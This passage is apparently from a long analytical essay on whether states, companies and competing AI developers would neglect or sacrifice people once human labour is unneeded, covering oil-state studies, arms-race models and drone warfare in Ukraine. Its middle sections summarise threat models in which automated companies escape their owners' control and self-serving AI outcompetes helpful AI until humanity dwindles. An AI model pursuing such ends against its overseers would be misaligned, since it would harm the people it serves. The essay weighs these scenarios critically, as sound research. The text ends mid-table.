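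Those figures measure different things, since infant mortality counts deaths before the first birthday and child mortality usually counts deaths before the fifth. Comparing each country with its own past is safer, and gives a fall of 94 percent in Oman and 59 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Even this is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea, because its big oil fields only started producing in the mid-1990s, nearly thirty years after Oman began exporting oil.

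Even after Oman had oil, its government at first spent little on its people. Sultan Said spent 75 percent of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3 percent on health and 0.8 percent on education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India by educating its people. Meanwhile a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar turned Marxist and set out to free the whole country, and in 1970 a second group attacked in the north. That July Said's son Qaboos overthrew him with British help. Under Qaboos, the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. He also kept spending heavily on the army, and had defeated the Dhofar rebels by 1976.

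Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern around the world. In oil-rich states where a mass movement threatened to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than in similar oil states without such a threat. They found no consistent gain when the rebels wanted to break away, or when the country had no oil to pay for welfare. The result held for left-wing movements but not for the few religious and fascist ones. These rulers bought support while also increasing repression. The study didn't test the intelligence curse's prediction that oil states without a threat treat people worse than states without oil.

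The logic of buying off a revolt also shows what AI might change. Suppose a ruler can spend 30 a year on welfare, which makes him likelier to stay in power. He pays if

p₁(Y − 30) > p₀Y

where Y is his income, p₁ is his chance of keeping power if he pays, and p₀ is his chance if he doesn't. All the numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Y | p₀ | p₁ | Expected income without welfare | Expected income with welfare | Does he pay? |
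|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rebels | 100 | 50% | 90% | 50 | 63 | Yes |
| Surveillance weakens them | 100 | 90% | 95% | 90 | 66.5 | No |
| AI also makes him rich | 1,000 | 90% | 95% | 900 | 921.5 | Yes |
| Control becomes almost perfect | 1,000 | 99% | 99.5% | 990 | 965 | No |

In the third row, the rebels are as weak as in the second, but welfare costs the ruler such a small share of his income that he pays for it as insurance against rebellion. People therefore lose this protection only if the ruler's control improves faster than his wealth grows.

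Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on threats of revolt. A threatened ruler still has an incentive to neglect people, he can return to repression later, and AI will let him spot nearly every threat in time. The second reason fits Oman badly. Its left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet Eibl and Hertog report that it still provides generous public services. The third reason is much stronger, since none of the rulers in Eibl and Hertog's study had AI surveillance or armed drones.

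Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are some evidence against the idea that being needed protects people. Nearly nine in ten residents there are foreigners, who do most of the work. The citizens, whose labour the state could largely do without, get free schooling and health care and often a comfortable government job. Migrant builders, who are needed, get far less and usually have to leave when their jobs end. Citizenship seems to matter more than usefulness in these countries, although it is easier to be generous to a small group of citizens than to a country of 100 million.

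*The Intelligence Curse* cites *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) for the claim that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while established democracies did not. But the study covers only 12 developing countries, and it measures changes from the peak of discoveries, after which new finds became rarer. Masi and Ricciuti compared each country with a weighted mix of others whose democracy scores had followed the same path before the peak. Twenty-five years after its peak, Cameroon scored −4 on a scale from −10 to 10, while its comparison mix scored about 5. Across the sample, democracy was on average 8 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

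Only India and Colombia were highly democratic before the peak, and neither changed significantly afterwards. Two countries are a very small basis for a rule, and Norway isn't in the sample. Masi and Ricciuti suggest that rulers tightened control to keep the remaining oil, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the finding may not apply to AI, because Drago and Laine's central point is that AI doesn't run out.

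In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Brock Smith (2013) studied countries that weren't resource-rich until they made major discoveries after 1950. Their income per head rose and stayed higher, education improved and fewer infants died, but their democratic institutions suffered. This outcome is much closer to relative disempowerment than to a population left to starve.

### Could votes, shares or kindness be enough?

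Norway found its oil after more than sixty years as a stable democracy, with honest officials and working courts. Drago and Laine agree that good government saved it from the resource curse, but they doubt that many other countries can copy it, because freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row. They may be too pessimistic in the case of AI, since many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, which was a democracy long before it had AI. The bigger problem with the comparison is that Norway still depends on its people's work. About 70 percent of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and people staff its hospitals and its army. No country has yet tested whether democracy survives when most people's work is worth almost nothing.

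Voters can neglect people too. In 2021 the United States expanded its payments to parents, and child poverty fell to 5.2 percent by a measure that counts benefits as income. Congress let the expansion lapse, and child poverty rose to 12.4 percent the next year, partly because other pandemic aid had also ended.

If wages disappear, people might live on shares in what AI earns. Norway's oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, though it belongs to the state. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of dependence and argue that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state. A government that hands out AI's profits gains power over its people while needing them less. Shares that people own directly would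 be harder to cut than a yearly payment, but they would keep their value only as long as courts and police enforced the owners' rights.

The size of the payments may matter as well. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that giving people a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict while a small share can trigger it, and that paying people directly prevents it best. So a ruler who still fears a revolt might be safer paying no dividend than a small one.

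Rulers may also care about people for other reasons. In 2020 governments shut down large parts of their economies to slow a virus that mostly killed people past working age. Fear of older voters could explain this in a democracy, but China's rulers, who face no competitive elections, did it too. They may have feared unrest or overwhelmed hospitals, so the shutdowns don't prove they acted out of kindness. Still, rulers who cared only about what each person produced would probably not have closed factories to protect pensioners.

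Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but argue that incentives eventually win. Their example is the shift from bronze to iron. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth then became less concentrated. But this change took centuries, so we can learn little from it about how long a modern welfare state would last.

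### From neglect to death

If rulers stop needing people and can also stop revolts, they have less reason to pay for schools and clinics and can ignore more protests. *Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that humanity's loss of influence could plausibly lead to extinction, because the loss would be global and permanent and because human flourishing takes substantial resources. Neglect would cause extinction only if several other things were also true.

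People put out of work by AI could still support themselves if they kept enough land, water and energy. Most poor Congolese, for example, get very little from their government and survive by farming and trading with one another. People would lose that option if the owners of AI wanted the same land for power stations and data centres, or outbid them for it. They would then be in more danger than if they were merely unneeded, because someone would gain from removing them.

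For people to be left without support, outside help would also have to fail. Infant mortality more than halved even in Equatorial Guinea, the usual example of an oil state that neglects its people. Some of the credit belongs to Marathon Oil and its partners, which have helped pay for malaria control on the country's main island since 2004. If every government and company stopped needing people at about the same time, far fewer outsiders would have a reason to help.

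Finally, everyone able to pay for people's survival would have to refuse, or find the cost too high. Giving eight billion people $2.15 a day would cost about $6.3 trillion a year, roughly 6 percent of what the world now produces. If AI made the world economy ten times larger and prices stayed the same, the share would fall to about 0.6 percent. A few rich states could cover that, though one billionaire or one modest tax couldn't. But a low cost doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay. Rich countries give about a third of one percent of their national income in official aid, and every year children in poor countries die of diseases that are cheap to prevent.

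## Does competition force rivals to sacrifice people?

A ruler without rivals could easily afford to keep his people alive even if he didn't need them. If he has rivals, he has to worry about what they will do with the money they save by not supporting people they don't need. Generals and companies face similar pressure to accept risks to people, because whoever takes time to protect them may lose to someone who doesn't. Models of arms races help show when this pressure is strong.

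### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for two AI developers who can either work safely or cut corners. A developer who always cuts corners gets ahead but runs a risk, p, of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. If p is 30 percent, the expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

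| | B works safely | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A works safely | 59, 59 | 5.4, 85.1 |
| A cuts corners | 85.1, 5.4 | 47.6, 47.6 |

If B works safely, A can raise its payoff from 59 to 85.1 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 47.6 by doing the same and only 5.4 by working safely. So both cut corners and get 47.6 each, though each would get 59 if both worked safely.

With these payoffs, the dilemma exists only if p is between about 13 and 51 percent. Below 13 percent, both developers are better off if both race than if both work safely. Between 51 and 92 percent, each does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Above 92 percent, each does better by working safely, whatever the other does.

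The payoffs are the developers' own, so the deaths of other people in a disaster count only as much as the developers care about them. Similarly, a ruler who loses nothing when his soldiers die may see almost no downside to a race that is terrible for them. He then faces no dilemma and has no reason to want an agreement that ends the race. A higher P, the penalty he expects for each death, could give him a reason.

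### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described an arms race as two countries reacting to each other:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here x and y are the two countries' arms. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and α and β measure how much the cost of each country's own arms holds it back. The terms g and h are the countries' grievances, which are negative if a country is content. Arms settle at a steady level if αβ > kl and can grow without limit if αβ < kl.

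For example, if k and l are 0.2, α and β are 0.3, and both grievances are 1, each country's arms settle at 10. If k and l rise to 0.4, arms never settle and eventually grow by about 10 percent a year. This can happen even between contented countries once they have enough arms to frighten each other. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggression is defensiveness.

People enter these equations mainly through α and β. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, describes them as the objection to the cost of rearmament, which people bear through their taxes and work. If AI could produce weapons with little tax money or labor, or if rulers no longer had to listen to objections, α and β might fall. In the example, halving them to 0.15 turns the stable race into a runaway one, even though neither country has become more hostile.

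Richardson tested his equations on defence spending before the First World War. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, reproduces his figures. France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary together spent £199 million in 1909 and £289 million in 1913. The yearly increase rose almost linearly with total spending, as his equations predict for a runaway arms race, but there are only four data points.

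The economist Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that spending can also grow like this for internal reasons alone, such as the influence of arms makers, or because both countries fear a third. Most surveys find only limited evidence that countries follow stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to do so from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers. In another version of the equations, each country reacts only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, and arms levels always settle. Richardson thought this version inadequate because arms races do happen, but it shows that trying to keep level with a rival needn't lead to a runaway race.

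### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

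If nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so it gains εse/µ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when s = µ/(en), or teams choose full safety if that exceeds 1. These are the chances of disaster when µ is 1:

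| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them. More surprisingly, it is also more likely when teams know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and one that knows a rival is close behind will cut its safety to stay ahead.

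A large lead lets the leader be safer when every team knows about it. If the leader has safety level s and is Δ ahead, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team, where e is enmity, so it doesn't try to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e. If enmity is 0.5, a leader who is 0.2 ahead can keep a safety level of 0.4, and one who is 0.5 ahead doesn't need to take any risk.

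In this model, people are bystanders to the race rather than expendable. Enmity raises B, the gain from winning, until B outweighs the danger to people.

### Armies and companies that hand over to AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors applied similar reasoning to armies and companies in 2023. They imagine leaders who think a new use of AI carries a 10 percent chance of human extinction, but who expect a 99 percent chance of losing a war without it. If using the AI guaranteed victory, leaders would refuse only if they thought extinction was at least ten times as bad as defeat. Armies might also let machines order retaliation because people take too long to decide. A false alarm could then start a war that no government involved wanted.

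Their examples from business include the Boeing 737 Max, which Boeing hurried out to compete with Airbus. Its flight-control system caused two crashes that killed 346 people. Another example is the pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, which had cut maintenance and training as its profits fell, before a gas leak there killed thousands in 1984. These cases show companies saving time or money at the expense of lives. But Boeing benefited from its haste only until regulators grounded the 737 Max for twenty months after the crashes. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, so it would have done better to take longer.

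The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario without war in a 2021 forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. *TASRA* (2023) gives a version in which fully automated companies make deals faster and sell more cheaply than companies that keep human workers. Almost every company eventually automates or fails. The survivors trade with one another until their network can supply everything they need. For a while they still sell people cheap goods, and their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it. Once the companies no longer need people as workers or customers, they have no commercial reason to avoid harming them. In the 2021 post, humanity dies out without any single person or machine having caused it.

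Automation alone doesn't lead to the ending in Critch's scenario. A fully automated company that obeys its shareholders can produce as cheaply as any other and pay them the profits. It falls behind only if those payments slow its growth, or if it obeys laws that others ignore. The scenario therefore requires companies that escape their owners' control, or owners who can't afford to take any money out.

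### Would natural selection eliminate people?

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when AI systems that help people would outcompete ones that don't. In their model, a unit of AI either spends all its resources on copying itself or gives up a share, c, to help people. In each AI generation (one cycle of training and deployment), a shock such as a software failure hits every copy at once with probability p. People then preferentially restore the AI that helped them, so helping people insures an AI against shocks.

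If restoration is all that people offer, and they always recognise who helped, the share of helpful behaviour that natural selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p) × hₐ/hₕ

where hₐ is how well AI can restore itself and hₕ is how well people can restore it. (If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, f is 0 or 1.) With p at 2 percent and c at 10 percent, f can't exceed 20 percent. It reaches zero once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

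That may not be enough to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI speeds up human population growth, that AI serving only itself slows it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more numerous. If the two effects are equally strong and have no upper limit, people need f to be above 50 percent. If f is below the required level, the human population shrinks towards zero.

This result depends on AI being able to outgrow humanity without human help. If AI can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population leaves it too exposed to shocks to drive people to extinction. The result also requires AI that serves only itself to do enough harm to shrink the human population. Lo and Zhao assume this and don't derive it from any account of production or consumption. The model also doesn't specify whether people starve, die violently or just have fewer children.

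The elimination results also rest on the assumption that people give AI nothing in normal times. If rewards for helpful AI cover its cost, selection favours AI that always helps. Customers provide roughly this kind of reward today when they pay for useful software, but people without incomes couldn't.

AI can become less helpful without anyone intending it. As AI multiplies, each copy gets a smaller share of the help people can give, so that help is worth less to it. People may also leave it to others to check which systems deserve help, since everyone benefits from the checking but only some bear the burden. The outcome also depends on luck, because people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 simulations that started the same way but differed in when shocks happened.

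Selection can be slow. In three examples of what happens once people lose control over which AI gets copied, AI behaviour takes 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, to approach its long-run mix. Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

### A population as a burden

*Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*, a forum post, argues that states could let their people die even if every AI did exactly what its makers wanted and nobody wanted to commit genocide. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.)

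The post assumes that a nation's power comes from its armed forces and trade, and that both need labour and resources. That is roughly right, although allies also matter. A state that killed its own people therefore used to weaken itself by destroying labour. But the need for labour never fully protected people, since the Nazi regime killed workers it needed.

The post next observes that most capital produces things for people, such as food, housing and entertainment. That is true today, but most spending on these things goes beyond what people need to survive. The post assumes that AI will automate most labour, and concludes that power will no longer require a population. But the remaining work might include repairing the machines or guarding the ruler, which would still require people. The post also assumes that states can redirect what they spend on people to weapons and exports. That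 is easy with electricity and steel, but much harder with apartment blocks.

The last premise is that nations compete for power, and that a nation many times stronger than another can overrun it. The post concludes that a state could become many times stronger by letting its people die, and that any state that refused would lose to one that did. One state would be enough to start the race. Other states would be unlikely to stop it, because they would have to attack a nuclear power based on a forecast.

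"Many times stronger" is the weakest step in the argument, because keeping people alive takes much less than they normally consume. In 1943 Britain spent about half its national income on the war and still fed its population. A ruler who wants more weapons can cut living standards before letting anyone die. If bare survival costs about 6 percent of output, as $2.15 a day for everyone would today, letting people die as well would free only roughly another 6 percent of output.

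If nuclear weapons deter attacks on a country that abandons its people, as the post suggests, they should also deter rivals from overrunning one that keeps feeding its people. One reply to the post makes a similar point, that a country with fewer drones could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. This deterrent protects only countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them, and the reply warns that more countries would want them.

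The same commenter doubts that states would actively kill their people, if only because of inertia. The post's author answers that states wouldn't have to, since people would starve once land, food and water went to other uses.

### What upkeep costs in a race

A small saving could still decide the race if it compounds. Imagine two states that start with the same output, to which people contribute nothing. One reinvests all its output, which therefore grows continuously at a rate r. The other first pays for its people's upkeep, which initially takes a share s of output, and reinvests the rest.

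If upkeep stays fixed, the paying state's output approaches 1 − s times its rival's. For example, if s is 10 percent and r is 50 percent a year, the paying state ends up with 90 percent of its rival's output, which puts it only about eleven weeks behind. If upkeep instead stays at a share s of output, the paying state grows more slowly permanently, and after t years its rival is larger by a factor of e^(srt).

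| Upkeep | r | Rival's output after 20 years, as a multiple of the paying state's |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10% of initial output | 50% | 1.11 |
| 10% of output | 50% | 2.72 |
| 10% of output | 5% | 1.11 |
| 1% of output | 50% | 1.11 |
| 50% of output | 50% | 148 |

In the second row, the rival has a large advantage, but by then the paying state's output and its spending on its people have both grown about 8,000-fold. If it had kept upkeep fixed for those 20 years, it would have had about 90 percent of its rival's output, and it could then have raised its people's income a hundredfold for about 0.05 percent of its own output. In this example, a state falls far behind its rival if it gives its people a constant share of its growing wealth, but it loses much less ground if it only keeps them alive.

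Even eleven weeks could matter if the first state to develop a decisive technology wins everything, as in the race that Armstrong and his colleagues describe. A state in such a race might cut people's upkeep to win. But it would need to do so only for a short time, and few people would die if it had stored enough food.

### If land or energy runs short

The example assumes that states can always build more. Suppose instead that each state has 100 plots of land, which it can cover with crops or solar panels, and its people need 10 of them for food. While some plots are empty, growing food takes no land away from the machines. Once every plot is in use, a state that feeds its people has 90 plots for its machines, compared with 100 for a rival that doesn't.

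The rival's advantage is then 11 percent, and it stops growing unless the rival can use it to seize more land. But the incentive to abandon people does not shrink either. If output could grow without limit, the fixed amount needed to support people would soon be a negligible share of it. Here, people always occupy a tenth of the land, so a ruler could gain 11 percent at any time by clearing them off it.

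The rival's advantage grows with the amount of land people need. If they used 45 plots instead of 10, the rival would have 1.8 times as much land for its machines as a ruler who feeds them. Farming takes up nearly half the world's habitable land, but most of that is for livestock, so a ruler could feed people from much less. Fixed cash payments wouldn't protect people in this situation, because rising land prices would make food more expensive.

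### Reasons to doubt that it is inevitable

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't think the United States and China are in an AI arms race. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that AI makes up only about 1 percent of the US defence budget. He sees a competition to adopt AI, in which the advantage goes to whichever armed forces learn to use it best, even if they didn't have it first. He thinks the same was true of tanks and aircraft. An army in such a competition needs officers and engineers who understand both war and machines, so it has a reason to look after them.

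The budget share is weaker evidence than it sounds because private companies pay for most AI development. Scharre still worries about a race for speed. He expects fighting to become faster and more automated over several decades, and thinks what works in battle will determine how far this goes. He knows of no good way to pause a war as stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too wildly.

Racing may also be against a state's own interests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the argument for racing amounts to a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing is more dangerous and probably less beneficial than its supporters expect, and that it makes rivals more likely to race. If that is right, a state can do better by holding back even without an agreement, though its leaders would have to believe this.

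Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can also agree to go slowly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop a technology that could cause a disaster for both. They race if the danger is low. Greater danger, faster progress on safety and more patience all make it easier for them to hold back together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews this research, adds that holding back together is harder when firms can hide their capabilities.

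Armstrong and his colleagues found instead that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. The teams in their model race once and cannot make a deal, so they can use the knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that want to keep a deal need to know whether the other side is cheating. Scharre notes that software is much harder to count than tanks or aircraft, so states may struggle to verify such a deal. They might find it easier to check whether a rival is feeding its people, but China hid the scale of its 1959–61 famine from most of the outside world for about two decades.

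A state with a secure lead can also escape the pressure to sacrifice its people. In the upkeep example, a state that starts with twice its rival's output could spend 10 percent of output on its people for almost fourteen years before the rival caught up, and could pay a fixed amount of upkeep forever. But a lead only makes it possible to look after people, and a ruler who feels safe from foreign enemies might care even less whether his people are loyal.

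Even in a close race, treating people badly can help the other side. Nazi Germany drove out many physicists of Jewish descent, and several of them, including Hans Bethe, later worked on the American atomic bomb. A ruler whose machines depend on 100,000 technicians has to keep them from defecting. If each technician insisted on protecting 50 relatives and friends, the ruler would have to look after up to five million people, only a twentieth of a country of 100 million.

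People could also be useful as insurance. If one cyberattack could disable all of a state's machines, the state would want people who could restart them, much as AI wants such people in Lo and Zhao's model. But restarting the power stations would take far fewer than 100 million people.

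## Are machines sparing soldiers in Ukraine or using them up?

Ukraine and Russia have been at full-scale war since February 2022, under the kind of pressure that arms-race models describe. Both now have machines that can do some of an infantryman's work. Ukraine sends ground robots on tens of thousands of trips a month near the front. Russia uses them too, but it still attacks mainly with infantry and has lost several times as many soldiers as Ukraine.

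### Tens of thousands of trips

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026, 14,059 in May and 31,398 in October, according to Slovo i Dilo's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). Bidochko puts the year's total at more than 100,000 by 20 August, and the monthly figures add up to about 171,000 by the end of October. The ministry's figures cover deliveries and evacuations. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* describes the roughly 9,000 missions in March as armed, which looks like a misreading of the same count. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, combat makes up only about 2 percent of robot tasks.

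Some of the growth may reflect better record-keeping. The number of units reporting missions rose from 117 to 230 in the first five months of the year, according to LB.ua's *Українські військові здійснили більше 50 тисяч місій із застосуванням НРК* (2026). Missions per unit stayed at a little over 60 a month, so the early growth came from more units using robots, or at least reporting their use. Units also earn points for missions, which they can exchange for drones, robots and parts. This gives them a reason to log every mission, and it makes losing a robot less of a setback for a commander, because points from successful missions help replace it.

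An infantryman can carry about 20 kilograms over a distance, while a supply robot can carry 200 to 600, according to TechRadar's *'UGVs are the new future of warfare'*. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 300 tons in January 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier. Soldiers on foot would have needed about 15,000 trips to carry that much.

The Jerusalem Post reports that the Third Army Corps, which includes the brigade, wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of 2026. That will be harder in combat than in supply work, because a robot can't clear a trench or a building the way an infantry team can. Most armed robots last about a day before their batteries run out or the Russians destroy them, and soldiers then have to come forward to hold the ground or at least change the batteries.

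The corps sent 28 robots against Russian positions near Lyman in eastern Ukraine in late October, according to Russian accounts. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) relays that 18 carried pairs of anti-tank grenade launchers, two had automatic grenade launchers and eight were rolling bombs. Russian drones reportedly destroyed them all. Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, and its exact location and whether infantry took part are unclear. At $30,000 to $50,000 each, the robots would have cost $0.8 million to $1.4 million in total. An infantry assault that failed as badly could have killed dozens of people, though perhaps no officer would have ordered one. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the defeat won't matter much because Ukraine is building so many robots that the next 28 might get through.

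### Prisoners, bonuses and the dead

Russia's clearest case of treating soldiers as expendable is the battle for Bakhmut, a town in the Donetsk region that fell in May 2023 after about ten months of fighting. The Wagner Group, a private army run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, offered Russian prisoners a pardon for six months' service. Prigozhin told them that Wagner would shoot deserters. Payment records published in 2024 by the BBC's Russian service and the news outlet Mediazona show that Wagner recruited about 48,000 prisoners and that about 17,000 of them, more than one in three, died at Bakhmut. Prigozhin admitted that about 10,000 prisoners and a similar number of other fighters had died.

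Wagner often sent prisoners forward in small groups so that the Ukrainians would give away their positions by shooting at them. Like the coal companies that leased convicts in Alabama, it had paid nothing for these men and could get more. Prigozhin said that he cared less about taking the town than about wearing down the Ukrainian army there, much as Falkenhayn later claimed to have planned at Verdun.

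Most new Russian soldiers now sign up for money or come from prisons, according to Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026). Russia's defence ministry took over prison recruitment in 2023. In September 2026 about 1,000 people a day were signing contracts, for an average bonus of 2.2 to 2.3 million roubles (about $27,000), according to figures from the Ukrainian organisation Join Ukraine, reported in Finance.ua's *Скільки росія витрачає за день на залучення контрактників* (2026). The federal government pays 400,000 roubles of the bonus and the regions pay the rest.

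Recruiting soldiers is getting more expensive for Russia. Janis Kluge, a researcher in Germany who tracks regional budgets, estimates that about 234,000 people signed contracts between January and August 2026, 10 percent fewer than a year earlier, although the average regional bonus had reached a record of almost 1.8 million roubles. RBC-Ukraine's *Охочих у РФ йти "на СВО" поменшало попри збільшення виплат* (2026) reports his estimate and adds that Yakutia postponed pay rises for public employees because of recruitment costs. Other regions have cut their bonuses, and St Petersburg now pays the minimum of 400,000 roubles. Meduza's *Russia’s Defense Ministry proposed bigger bonuses for new soldiers* (2026) reports that on 4 December the ministry proposed raising both the federal bonus and the regional minimum to 600,000 roubles, then dropped the plan within hours.

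Join Ukraine also claims that soldiers pay their commanders 200,000 to 300,000 roubles to stay out of assaults for a week or two. It has an obvious interest in making the Russian army look bad. If the claim is true, commanders can make money from the danger of assaults, and the men who can't pay go first.

Counts of the Russian dead vary mainly with the standard of proof. Volunteers working with Mediazona and the BBC had identified 286,000 by name by 6 November 2026. That month, hackers gave journalists death records from Rosstat, the state statistics agency. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) counts at least 490,000 registered military deaths by the end of September and estimates about 700,000 including unregistered deaths. The journalists checked the records against their list of names, inheritance cases, court rulings and Rosstat's previously published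 statistics.

The lower figure is more reliable than the higher one. The journalists got from 490,000 to 700,000 by estimating how many deaths officials had not yet registered. Fakti.bg's *New Estimate Reveals Scale of Russian Losses* (2026) gives the total as at least 720,000 and says most of the uncertainty is in the last 12 months. Rosstat denies that the leak happened. But relatives have reported more than 160,000 soldiers missing since 2023, and fewer than a tenth of them have turned up alive, so the true number is very likely well above 490,000.

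Ukraine's losses are smaller but still very large. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in July 2026 that 125,000 to 150,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died, while other sources put the dead and missing above 200,000. Depending on which figures are right, Russia has lost between three and a half and nearly six soldiers for each Ukrainian one. But Russia has four or five times as many people as the territory Kyiv controls, so its heavier losses don't mean it will run out of soldiers first.

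### How drones changed the infantryman's position

Aerial drones created much of the danger that Ukraine's robots now reduce. The best known is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small explosive aircraft that typically costs hundreds of dollars. A pilot steers it into its target by watching its camera feed. So many now fly over the front that ordinary vehicles can hardly bring in supplies, rotate troops or collect the wounded, as The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) describes.

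Soldiers therefore walk to and from their positions, sometimes as far as 25 kilometres. Some have stayed at the front for months because leaving was too dangerous. The drones also make soldiers spread out. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that no more than 12 people hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front in some sectors. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, says infantry now does only a tenth of the tasks it did before the constant threat from the air.

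Russian attackers have had to spread out too. For most of the year before October 2025 they relied on small groups of infantry, and when they then sent 29 armoured vehicles at Ukrainian lines near Dobropillia, they lost 15 without breaking through, according to Ukrainian brigades quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Six-hour tank assault, 29 armored vehicles, zero breakthroughs* (2025). In 2026 Biletskyi described Russians slipping behind his lines one or two at a time. A lone soldier is harder to spot than a column of tanks, but he has nobody to carry him out if he is hit.

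Drones probably made soldiers easier to kill well before robots began to protect them. FPV drones were common along the front by 2024, whereas Ukraine ran only about 2,900 robot missions even in November 2025. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supply run by truck killed its driver once in 1,000 trips before drones, and that drones then forced soldiers to walk and raised the risk to one in 50. Using robots for 1,000 trips would save 20 lives compared with walking, but only one compared with truck runs before drones.

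That comparison makes drones look slightly worse for soldiers than they are, because artillery and mines were already killing many infantrymen, and Ukraine's own drones stop some attacks before they reach its trenches.

Not being able to evacuate the wounded may partly explain why so many Russians have died. Ukraine's General Staff counts about 1.64 million Russians killed or wounded, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000* (2026). If 700,000 of them are dead, more than four in ten casualties were fatal. The CSIS estimates put the Ukrainian share at about one in four. But the Russian share combines two unrelated counts, and it is too high if the General Staff missed many of the wounded.

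### Six robots for one soldier

In November 2025, a Ukrainian medical battalion lost six robots trying to rescue a wounded soldier before a seventh got through. The soldier had a shattered foot, and one account, Soldier magazine's *Robot rescue*, puts him about 30 kilometres behind Russian lines. Aerial drones kept him alive by dropping food and water. The seventh robot ran over a mine and lost a wheel halfway there, but its operators could still steer it. It covered 37 of the 64 kilometres in that condition, according to Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory*.

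At TechRadar's average price of $30,000, the six robots cost $180,000, assuming they were average machines and none were recovered. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) puts an armed robot at $10,000 to $30,000. At the low end, the six would cost $60,000.

The table compares the higher figure with what each state pays to a dead soldier's family and to a new recruit, converted at 84 roubles or 45 hryvnias to the dollar. The families' payments are the 12.4 million roubles that Vladimir Putin promised in March 2022 and the 15 million hryvnias that Ukraine promised the same year. The recruits' payments are Russia's average signing bonus and the 1 million hryvnias that Ukraine began offering volunteers aged 18 to 24 in 2025 for a year's service. The table leaves out wages, training and equipment.

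| | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
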